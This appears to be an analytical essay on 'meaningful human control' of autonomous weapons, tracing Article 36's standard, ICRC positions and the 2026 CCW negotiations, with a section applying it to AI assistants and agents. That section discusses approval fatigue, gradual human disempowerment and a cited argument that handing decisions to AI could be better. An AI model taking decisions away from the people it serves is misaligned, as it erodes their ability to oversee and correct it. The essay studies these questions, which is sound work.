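# Meaningful human control: the autonomous weapons standard and what it can test in AI assistants

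## What is meaningful human control, and why apply it to AI assistants?

Meaningful human control is a standard for the part people should play when a weapon can select and attack targets on its own. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons cause, coined the phrase in 2013. Its *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memo for diplomats who met in Geneva that November, gives an example of someone without such control: a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person takes part in every attack but doesn't control any of them, because the weapon would hit the same things if the light were wired directly to the trigger.

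### The weapons and the law

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. According to the Geneva memo, its sensors, targeting software and weapon can be in different places, connected only by a communications link. The memo's example is the sensor-fused munition, which armies already had in 2013. A commander picks an area and launches the munition over it. The sensors search for a set pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the munition strikes the first match. The commander never chooses the vehicle, which could be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, because their engines are warm too.

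Most of the argument concerns a weapon's "critical functions". These include acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely associated with the law of war. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports the ICRC's list. Selecting and attacking matter most. A drone that merely lands itself is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

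Officials and engineers often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person out of the loop does neither. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the first two terms the same way for civilian AI. These labels describe where the person is but not what they can do, so even the person at the fire button counts as fully in the loop. For this reason, UNIDIR thought "control" was the more precise word, and that "meaningful" rightly drew attention to the quality of the control.

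The legal background is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Three of its duties come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians as far as possible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

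The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a dispute in which proportionality was central. In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the system assessed the IHL principles properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements side by side. They are compatible only if "human control" means very little, perhaps only that somebody set the mission's parameters, a condition that every proposed weapon already met. *Killer Robots* also objected to the ministry's description of proportionality as a problem difficult "for a machine to solve". No rule fixes the point at which civilian harm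 outweighs military advantage, so Article 36 saw proportionality as a moral judgement for which someone has to take responsibility, rather than a problem to solve.

So Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Its first list had three requirements: adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive human action to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome. Article 36 published the paper on the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

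The main diplomatic forum for the debate is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), which Human Rights Watch (2016) describes as the CCW's term for fully autonomous weapons. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states negotiate through their own delegations, has continued the work and produced drafts.

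### From key elements to criteria

Critics complained from the start that "meaningful" was vague. Article 36 more or less agreed in a background paper that its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for the April 2016 CCW meeting. The paper argued that the word marks a threshold states still have to define, and that they would have to do the same for "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". (The United States had already chosen "appropriate levels of human judgment" for its own policy.) UNIDIR had made a similar defence two years earlier, pointing out that IHL treaties have long used terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them.

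The 2016 paper assumes that almost nobody accepts a machine that applies force without any human control, or thinks a person provides that control just by pressing the fire button. It therefore argues that human control is necessary and must be substantive, and it sets out four key elements of such control.

- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and works in a manner that its practical users can understand.
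- Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. A commander has to know what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, including the ones nobody intended, and who else is in the area.
- Timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. Someone chooses to activate the weapon while the information is still fresh, and if the weapon will operate for long, someone can stop it.
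- Accountability to a certain standard, reaching past the commander to the people who build and maintain the system and supply the information.

The elements interact. Information about a place becomes outdated as people enter and leave, and less detailed as the area grows. So in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less control, no matter how good the sensors are.

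The list rests on a legal argument. IHL addresses people, and its rules on precaution require those who plan or decide upon an attack to judge a specific objective in the circumstances of the moment. Article 36 argues that a machine therefore may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. The paper acknowledges that the weak point is the word "attack", because one attack can include several strikes on several vehicles. If the vehicles are close together in an area the commander knows, a single judgement may reasonably cover them all. If they are spread over a wider area, at some point the judgement no longer concerns a specific objective, but the law does not say where that point is. Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden what counts as an attack until a person could approve a whole campaign as one. The British government held in 2013 that existing IHL was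 sufficient to regulate such weapons, but this is hard to accept if the weapons can change what "attack" means in the law.

The four elements can be turned into four criteria for judging a particular human role, though they don't match one to one: time, information, intervention and accountability. Predictability and transparency are properties of the machine, but they matter to the overseer (the person whose judgement is supposed to govern what the system does) mainly because they affect what that person can know, so they belong under information. Reliability belongs there too, and also under intervention, since an overseer can't intervene with a stop control that fails. Article 36's list puts judgement and intervention under one heading, but they can fail separately, because an overseer might have an hour to think and no way to halt an action already under way, or a working stop button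 and only two seconds to decide. Accountability carries over unchanged, but Roff and Moyes add in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that it depends on there having been a person who could act or intervene in time.

Neither 2016 paper quantifies any of this. Roff and Moyes say "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm at stake. At the fast end, they allow another system or process to intervene instead of a human, which is a large concession in a document about human control. Scholars have since proposed tighter definitions, some of which are easier to test.

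### From weapons to assistants

The four elements can apply beyond weapons, and Roff and Moyes first state them as conditions for human control over technology in general before turning to the use of force. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" of current AI products to several older traditions. The practice of having a person authorise consequential actions comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. The paper argues that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task with little direct human involvement. Users who must approve prompt after prompt to keep an agent running develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which puts them in nearly the same position as the person who presses the fire button when the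 light comes on.

With AI assistants, too, a single decision can stretch to cover many actions. A user may give the same "go ahead" to a two-line email or to several days of an agent's work.

The stakes are different with AI assistants, though. One careless click in an office rarely kills anybody, and the user has usually asked for the help. The case for applying a weapons standard here rests on the possible combined effect of many such clicks. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their collective influence without any sudden seizure of power by machines. Institutions have looked after people partly because they needed them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour has little incentive to keep them represented, and AI may also give it new ways to shape what they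 think and whether they can organise. Each step towards this outcome may be sensible, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such outcomes are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, arguing that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that if an aligned AI would decide better, keeping the decisions could be the worse mistake. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

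The objection about handover is strong against anyone who wants people to keep doing everything themselves, but much weaker against a concern with control in Article 36's sense, because people delegate all the time and can still change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority. The concern is about losing that ability, and people who welcome a handover have as much reason as anyone to know whether one has already happened.

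Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. An assistant's behavior will not fix a state's tax base. At most, it could preserve some of the many small points at which a person can still object. Refusing to help with consequential work would keep the decision in human hands, but the user would lose the help and could take the request elsewhere. Doing the whole job would take the decision away from people. One proposal is for the assistant to do part of the task and leave a real decision to them.

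Parts of this already exist. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI moved away from training its models to choose between full compliance and outright refusal, a choice that works badly for requests that are safe to answer in general terms but dangerous to answer in detail. The paper is about harmful content, so it is a precedent for the form of a partial answer but not for its purpose. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from a research organisation, is closer to that purpose. Its draft instructions make the assistant an advisor, "not a decision-maker", which should still give a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context. In one scenario, an executive is about to divide computing power among rival teams in a single meeting. In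 the suggested response, the assistant first asks whether such a large decision deserves a better process, then offers a view when the executive says there is no time. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* lists gradual disempowerment among the risks that socially minded behaviour by AI systems could reduce.

An answer of this sort can be called an oversight-preserving completion. It does part of a requested task and leaves a specified decision to people who can understand and refuse it. Suppose a council officer asks an assistant to go through 200 applications to a hardship fund and award the money. The assistant checks them all against the published rules and prepares letters for the 180 on which the rules are clear. It leaves the other 20 to the grants panel, setting out for each one what the rules leave open, the evidence on either side and the missing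 documents. It tells the officer that the panel decides these cases, and it holds the payments until the panel has answered.

The panel could get the same reply, word for word, in different circumstances. It might receive the file ten minutes before the bank's cut-off, or the council's payment system might send the money at five o'clock whether or not anyone has replied. In either case the panel's control is nominal, because its members formally decide but could not realistically have changed the outcome. In a third case the reply itself changes, leaving out a doctor's letter that would have swayed two of the members, and nobody on the panel could notice the omission without opening the original application.

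This is why real and nominal control can look alike. The visible part, a closing line that gives the choice back to the user, is easy to produce. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people work with language models, says that keeping the final choice over something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over the action that follows. Existing tests mostly measure the visible part. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scored 25 language models on six behaviours that support users' agency, including deferring important decisions to the user. In each test of that behaviour, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life choice, says they will act on the answer, and argues that the model should decide. The researchers added the arguments because the models always handed the decision back in early trials. A second model then marks the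 reply against a rubric, taking points off from ten.

Sturgeon and colleagues found low-to-moderate support for agency overall, with wide differences between developers. Their method can detect an assistant that takes over a decision. It can't account for the time left, the payment system or the missing letter, so the reply that reached the panel ten minutes before the cut-off would get the same score as the one that arrived a week before.

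## What have states agreed since 2013, and what do they still dispute?

States agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and that lawful use requires human involvement. They disagree about whether existing law is sufficient, and they have never adopted the term "meaningful human control". In September 2026, the GGE accepted by consensus a report that makes "control and human judgment" a condition of lawful use. Eleven weeks later, the CCW's members could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

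### How the wording changed

The United States had its own formula before campaigners coined "meaningful human control". Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgement entirely before launch, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still affect the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so the level can differ between weapons or battles.

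In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to a Xinhua summary of Washington Post reporting (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). By late September the government had not published a new version, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version.

In 2019 the CCW's members, meeting in Geneva, endorsed eleven guiding principles, some of which appear in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The principles affirm that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They describe the human role as "human-machine interaction", which can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An engineer who sets a target profile years before a war is interacting with the machine in this sense,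 so the term committed states to very little. The GGE was more specific in its 2023 report, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* summarises. It held that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and should train the operators.

Later in 2023, the CCW's members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the result would be a treaty. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, produced the first rolling text in 2024. By December 2025 the text described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It called on states to ensure such control but did not expressly ban systems that lacked it.

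Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition but did not insist on a particular term for it. I think that was the right priority. A ban makes a weapon that leaves nobody in control unlawful in itself, whereas a state under a general duty to ensure control can always argue that its own mixture of training, planning and software is enough.

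### Five measures for keeping control

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, was provisional, under the usual diplomatic rule that no part has consensus until the whole does. It does not use the word "meaningful". Its third section, Box III, would prohibit the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under paragraph 6, lawful use requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and paragraph 7 lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure it.

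Item A puts the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control. Within that chain, a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they apply to how the system identifies, selects and engages targets, and gives due regard to ethical considerations. The item sets no time for this assessment, so a legal adviser could make it at headquarters weeks before anyone launches the weapon.

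Under item B, the people responsible for using the weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately. The draft suggests limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the system can undertake on its own. These limits turn Article 36's earlier point about area and time into settings that a commander could write into an order. The draft gives no figures. When some states later wanted to soften the measures, the ICRC replied that they were already general and set no maximum area or period.

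Under item C, the system may not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. If a weapon sent to destroy radar stations learned that lorries often park beside radars, it could not widen its search to lorries on its own.

Item D calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Because of the "or", a munition that disables itself after twenty minutes would satisfy item D even if nobody could intervene before then.

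Item E confines the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The ICRC would have preferred the earlier wording, which limited targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A bridge or a house becomes a military objective only because of its location or how an army uses it, and that status can change between launch and impact.

Most of these measures restrict the weapon and its surroundings. Later provisions address what people know. They cover testing, training, understandable interfaces and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Accountability has its own section. The draft limits how long the weapon operates and calls for timely deactivation, but it has nothing on how long a person needs to reach a decision.

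It also lacked an earlier version's requirement that the weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch asked in January for the requirement to be restored. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists similar wording among the elements of the draft that states should preserve, so such wording was back by 1 September.

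### Why the order of the words mattered

The GGE met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair's draft report, dated 7 July by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), still used "human judgement and control", with an assurance that this did not mean constant direct control. To bring in states that disliked the phrase, the chair then proposed "control and human judgment". In the new wording, "human" may apply only to "judgment", whereas before it applied to both nouns.

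Israel supported the change. In an automatic transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate explained that the joined phrase could lead readers to infer ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Israel held that people can exercise judgement by other means, such as the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom supported the change for a different reason. It argued that armed forces control their weapons through many mechanisms, of which human ones are only "one facet", but that the judgement the law demands has to remain human.

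Pakistan objected that "control" on its own could be read as a machine controlling itself. It pointed out that people set the area, duration and target profile, and that no other actor could. Human Rights Watch also wanted "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". Norway called "human judgment and control" already "a major concession", but was willing to accept the reversal if the rest of the text kept its substance.

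The two camps were closer than this suggests. Norway, Pakistan and China all favoured the older phrase but accepted that it did not require constant control. They disagreed with Israel about what a person must still be able to do after making the judgement. That dispute was about the next sentence in the chair's draft, which is not the adopted wording. Under that sentence, human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL.

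Pakistan's delegate objected to this proviso, arguing that a state could predict in good faith, before launch, that the weapon would comply, and so satisfy the paragraph "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to constrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act, and said that a diligent commander may lack that capacity. This is very close to the distinction between real and nominal control. Nigeria similarly said that indirect control should not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement".

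Israel disliked the proviso for the opposite reason, since it might require a human determination for each specific use. It wanted the paragraph to focus on the legal outcome and leave the decision-making process open. However, a test of outcomes alone gives no reason to examine what the person did.

Ireland proposed instead that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that in air defence, incoming threats arrive within seconds and no human could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. Norway answered that the Irish wording demanded less than Singapore and Finland feared. On Norway's reading, if the law requires a judgement at some moment, the person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. Norway noted that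 the duty of constant care in attack can require someone to reassess after activation if circumstances change.

That answer seems right to me as far as it goes, and it doesn't refute Singapore's case. If the law requires no fresh judgement in the seconds before an interception, an air-defence system can satisfy Norway's version through decisions people made in advance. The hard cases are longer missions, in which the facts have time to change and people have no communications link through which to respond.

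A state that backs the stronger phrase may still oppose strict limits on the weapons. China wanted human control as the core of the paragraph and backed the older word order, but it asked to remove the limits on duration and geographical scope from the measures beneath it, and to have deactivation capabilities included "as needed". Norway could accept the weaker phrase, but it asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements, because a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of attacks stays closer to what its commander intended. The latest draft had dropped that limit. Denmark was flexible on the phrase and welcomed the limit's removal.

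The delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh worried that such wording turns essential safeguards into options. The ICRC regarded the measures as a minimum because it holds that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects even where they don't directly control the weapon. The chair's opening line left the question open, and Norway praised it for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

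### What survived the last night

On the final afternoon the chair proposed to "stop the clock", which lets diplomats keep working past a deadline. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

American and Russian diplomats revised the text heavily during the last 15 hours of the talks, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). The article draws partly on the Washington Post, which saw documents and spoke to three people with knowledge of the talks. Much of the work took place with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, Tan writes. The two governments each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

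The edits removed the requirement that systems operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that they also removed a requirement for humans to review targets that an AI system had selected. Human Rights Watch says the edits also removed explainability and traceability, ethical considerations, and references to the weapons' design and development. It adds that the report now refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. A week later, the chair's own summary used a slightly wider expression, "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed this wording, and Norway thought it would still cover human rights law where that law applies in war.

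Some of the text the Americans deleted resembles the Pentagon's own directive. Tan notes that the 2023 version also relies on human judgement to check autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so Washington is unlikely to have considered all these safeguards unworkable. The US government can rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, and is now doing so, but an international text would be harder to change.

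The adopted report kept the reversed phrase. Introducing the report to the committee preparing the November conference, in den Bosch said it included a requirement for control and human judgement, a specification of how people exercise them, and "relevant measures". The report also requires that people be able to understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This account comes from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

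The report also partly settled what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 25 describes a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result and without intervention by a human operating the system. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls this a mixed success. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Without that condition, a sensor in a military network may count as part of the weapon because its data could feed an attack, and the combination may differ from one attack to the next. The system therefore has no fixed boundary, which makes it harder to establish who controls it.

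Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair recorded an understanding about targets, according to a United Nations transcript of the last day. If the people planning an attack have picked out a particular formation, that is a "specific group of targets". If they name only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still falls under the description. The sensor-fused munition that searches an area for any warm engine therefore counts as autonomous.

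Turkey then stated for the record that it was ready to join the consensus because, in its view, the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of use. It read "must" throughout the text as reflecting obligations that each state already had. It also held that the restriction on changing mission parameters allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Finally, it said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a legally binding instrument, whereas other states accepted the same paragraphs as such a step.

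### Does the law already require human control?

Austria, one of them, told the preparatory committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the report, citing the speed of the technology and the risk that many separate national interpretations would undermine international law. Austria said that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week. Panama, another supporter of a treaty, had argued in the GGE that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon results in a violation.

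According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

Russia told the same committee that international law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war in some respects. Russia also called human control important for compliance with IHL, but it wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the United States also largely prefers that states impose their own controls in accordance with IHL. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms at the November conference.

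The British and Chinese positions are harder to classify. The United Kingdom welcomed the September report, praised the CCW as the right forum for work grounded in IHL, and wanted a new mandate with broad support that would preserve the consensus. It did not join the 50 states, including Ireland, France and Germany, that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. China supported developing rules within the CCW and a next mandate that all parties could accept. Neither country told the preparatory committee that the result had to be binding.

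If IHL already requires human control, the states that consider existing law sufficient should lose little by accepting a treaty that says so. If it doesn't, the law has the gap that Austria and others want to close. Israel's answer in the GGE was that judgement and control are not "a standalone rule of IHL" but possible means of complying with existing rules, and that a state may choose other means. Denmark agreed that IHL contains no explicit rule of this kind, but concluded that using an autonomous weapon always takes some human involvement, because nobody could otherwise apply distinction, proportionality and precaution. I find Denmark's argument stronger, since those duties call for assessments that the law assigns to people. It establishes that a person must judge, but leaves open how much the person must be able to do afterwards, which a treaty could settle.

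### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The Irish-led group of 50 had proposed 25 days of negotiation during 2027, ending with a draft protocol. According to Jurist, the main advocates of a binding treaty were Austria, Mexico and five other states, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count used a looser test than September's figure of 76.

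None of these numbers could decide the matter, because any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is informative regardless. On Friday afternoon the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". This became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning, the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference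 to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only once drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Jurist. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the glass was half full or half empty (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

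Russia and the United States already had a veto over any future move to binding rules in the CCW, as did every other party, although Løvold concludes that they won one. The majority failed to get a commitment to binding rules, so the question of legal form will come back in 2028 under the same rule of consensus. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accurately warned that treaty negotiations might not start until after 2026, but was too pessimistic in doubting that the GGE would agree on its text.

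### Did vagueness help?

Vague wording made the September agreement easier. Turkey could accept the report as a restatement of existing law and Austria as the start of a treaty, but a more exact text would have lost the support of one of them. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that talk of "ban or bust" can conceal how much states already agree on. The debate over word order supports this, since both camps accept that control need not be constant. Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that leaving terms undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should then choose it "with our eyes open", since some actors may exploit the lack of definitions.

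Still, I think the text was weakened by the loss of specific conditions rather than by vagueness. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was vague too, but the drafts gave it content by surrounding it with such conditions. Several of them were removed on the last night, although the phrase itself was kept.

Article 36 gives the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. The requirement to review targets, now removed, would at least have given grounds to ask what this person had looked at. The remaining requirement is that people can understand the weapon's anticipated effects, and an officer elsewhere in the chain of command might meet it on everyone's behalf. The person at the button could then keep pressing it, knowing nothing, without obviously breaching the text.

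## Must people control the weapon itself, or only its effects?

The ICRC says the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Its delegate said this on 1 September 2026, in the debate on word order, according to a United Nations transcript. Users have to be able to anticipate what the weapon will do in a specific attack, direct it at a lawful target and limit the harm. If they can do all this before launch, they don't have to steer the weapon afterwards. In the ICRC's view, this follows from existing rules and adds no new standard.

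The requirement is demanding because whoever launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper dated December 2025, concludes that the user has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make. This covers anything that might trigger it, anywhere in the area, at any time while it is active, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee. Nobody can do this for an open-ended set of possible strikes, so the user has to restrict the weapon and its surroundings until few possibilities remain.

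The ICRC also takes a position on how many strikes a single judgement may cover, a question Article 36 left open in 2016. It counts each time the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, and it says these attacks all begin when the weapon is activated, because that is the last moment a person can assess them. On this view, a commander whose weapon strikes six vehicles has launched six attacks and should have been able to find each one lawful beforehand. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this. It does allow a commander to weigh several strikes together when they serve one concerted operation, such as destroying the radars of a single air-defence system, but the operation must have defined limits, so a commander cannot approve a whole campaign as one attack.

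A person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on fails this test because they can't anticipate any of the weapon's effects. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing what else in the area could trigger it also fails.

### Three kinds of control measure

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts the practical means of control into three kinds. Limits on the weapon restrict its types of target, the area and time in which it operates, and its effects, and include ways of making it shut down. Limits on the environment keep the weapon and civilians apart. Commanders can use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or put up barriers and warnings. The third kind, human interaction with the weapon, lets an operator supervise it and step in while it operates.

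Armed forces usually combine all three kinds of measure. The ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, and that most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. This is reassuring, but it offers little evidence of how well any one kind of measure would work alone.

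Mines are the exception. They are simple autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. Armies have used them with far fewer restrictions, and the results have been terrible.

### Two searches that nobody supervises

An invented example shows what limits on the weapon can achieve on their own. A commander sends an armed drone to destroy military lorries. The drone's sensors can't tell them apart from a common civilian model, and it attacks every lorry it finds. The search area contains no civilian lorries at launch, but new ones appear at an average rate of 0.01 per square kilometre per minute. The expected number the drone will meet is this rate multiplied by the search area and the search time.

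| | Large search | Small search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 square kilometres | 4 square kilometres |
| Duration | 30 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Expected civilian lorries | 0.01 × 100 × 30 = 30 | 0.01 × 4 × 5 = 0.2 |
| Chance of meeting at least one | almost 100% | about 18% |

The last row assumes that the lorries arrive independently. Nobody supervises either search, and the drone is equally bad at telling targets from civilians in both, but the small search exposes civilians to 1/150 of the danger. If the drone had enough ammunition for everything it met, a supervisor would have to prevent more than 99% of the mistaken strikes in the large search to make it as safe as the small one. Having an operator watch a screen therefore doesn't guarantee more control than an order that limits the search to a small area and a short time.

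The small search may still be unlawful, even though it is far more controlled than the large one. Discussing nearly the same case, the ICRC says an attack is indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against a type of troop carrier and could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The large search clearly fits this description. The small one may too, because it has almost a one-in-five chance of hitting a civilian lorry, and the ICRC doesn't say how high the chance must be for the expectation to be reasonable.

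The small search also finds fewer military lorries, 1/150 as many if they too are spread evenly. It therefore makes sense only for a commander who already has a good idea where they are. In effect, the limit means people must find out before launch what they would otherwise have left to the drone's sensors.

The limit is also easy to defeat by repetition. A commander who sends out 150 small searches in a row, without looking again between them, should expect 30 civilian lorries, the same as in the large search. The small area protects civilians only if someone with fresh information decides on each launch and can decide against it.

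The same problem affects a cap on the number of engagements, which the chair dropped from the draft in August. A drone with four missiles can make at most four mistakes, but that limit doesn't prevent the first one. Italy objected that a cap could lead to a proliferation of systems, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning's debate. Czechia added that a system facing many incoming threats may need many engagements in a very short time. Both objections are fair to a cap on its own, but they don't apply to Norway's version, which requires someone to authorise the weapon again before it continues once it reaches the cap.

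The least certain number in the example is the rate of 0.01, because the commander had to estimate it. If a nearby town starts to evacuate and the rate rises tenfold, the expected number of civilian lorries rises to two in the small search and 300 in the large one. The ICRC points out that such changes are more likely in a larger area or a longer search. Increasing the area or time therefore raises the expected number of encounters and also makes the estimate less reliable.

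### What small areas and short times can't fix

Limits on area or time are of little use if the commander doesn't know what the weapon will react to, or if a target can become protected within seconds. The ICRC wants bans for these cases. Its first call for binding rules, in May 2021, already proposed two bans, along with limits on all other autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021).

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to firing blind. Its main examples are weapons whose behaviour machine learning can change after launch, and swarms that collectively behave in ways nobody programmed. In the lorry example, the figure of 0.01 would be meaningless if the drone learned to attack vans as well.

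The case against swarms is less clear-cut. The ICRC argues that a commander could know a swarm's behaviour only as a probability distribution, which would hardly be enough to anticipate its effects. But artillery officers also rely on probabilities to estimate where shells will fall. The objection should depend on whether anyone has measured the distribution in conditions like those of the attack, and whether its worst plausible outcomes are tolerable. The ICRC's own standard, a "reasonable degree of certainty", could permit a swarm that meets both conditions.

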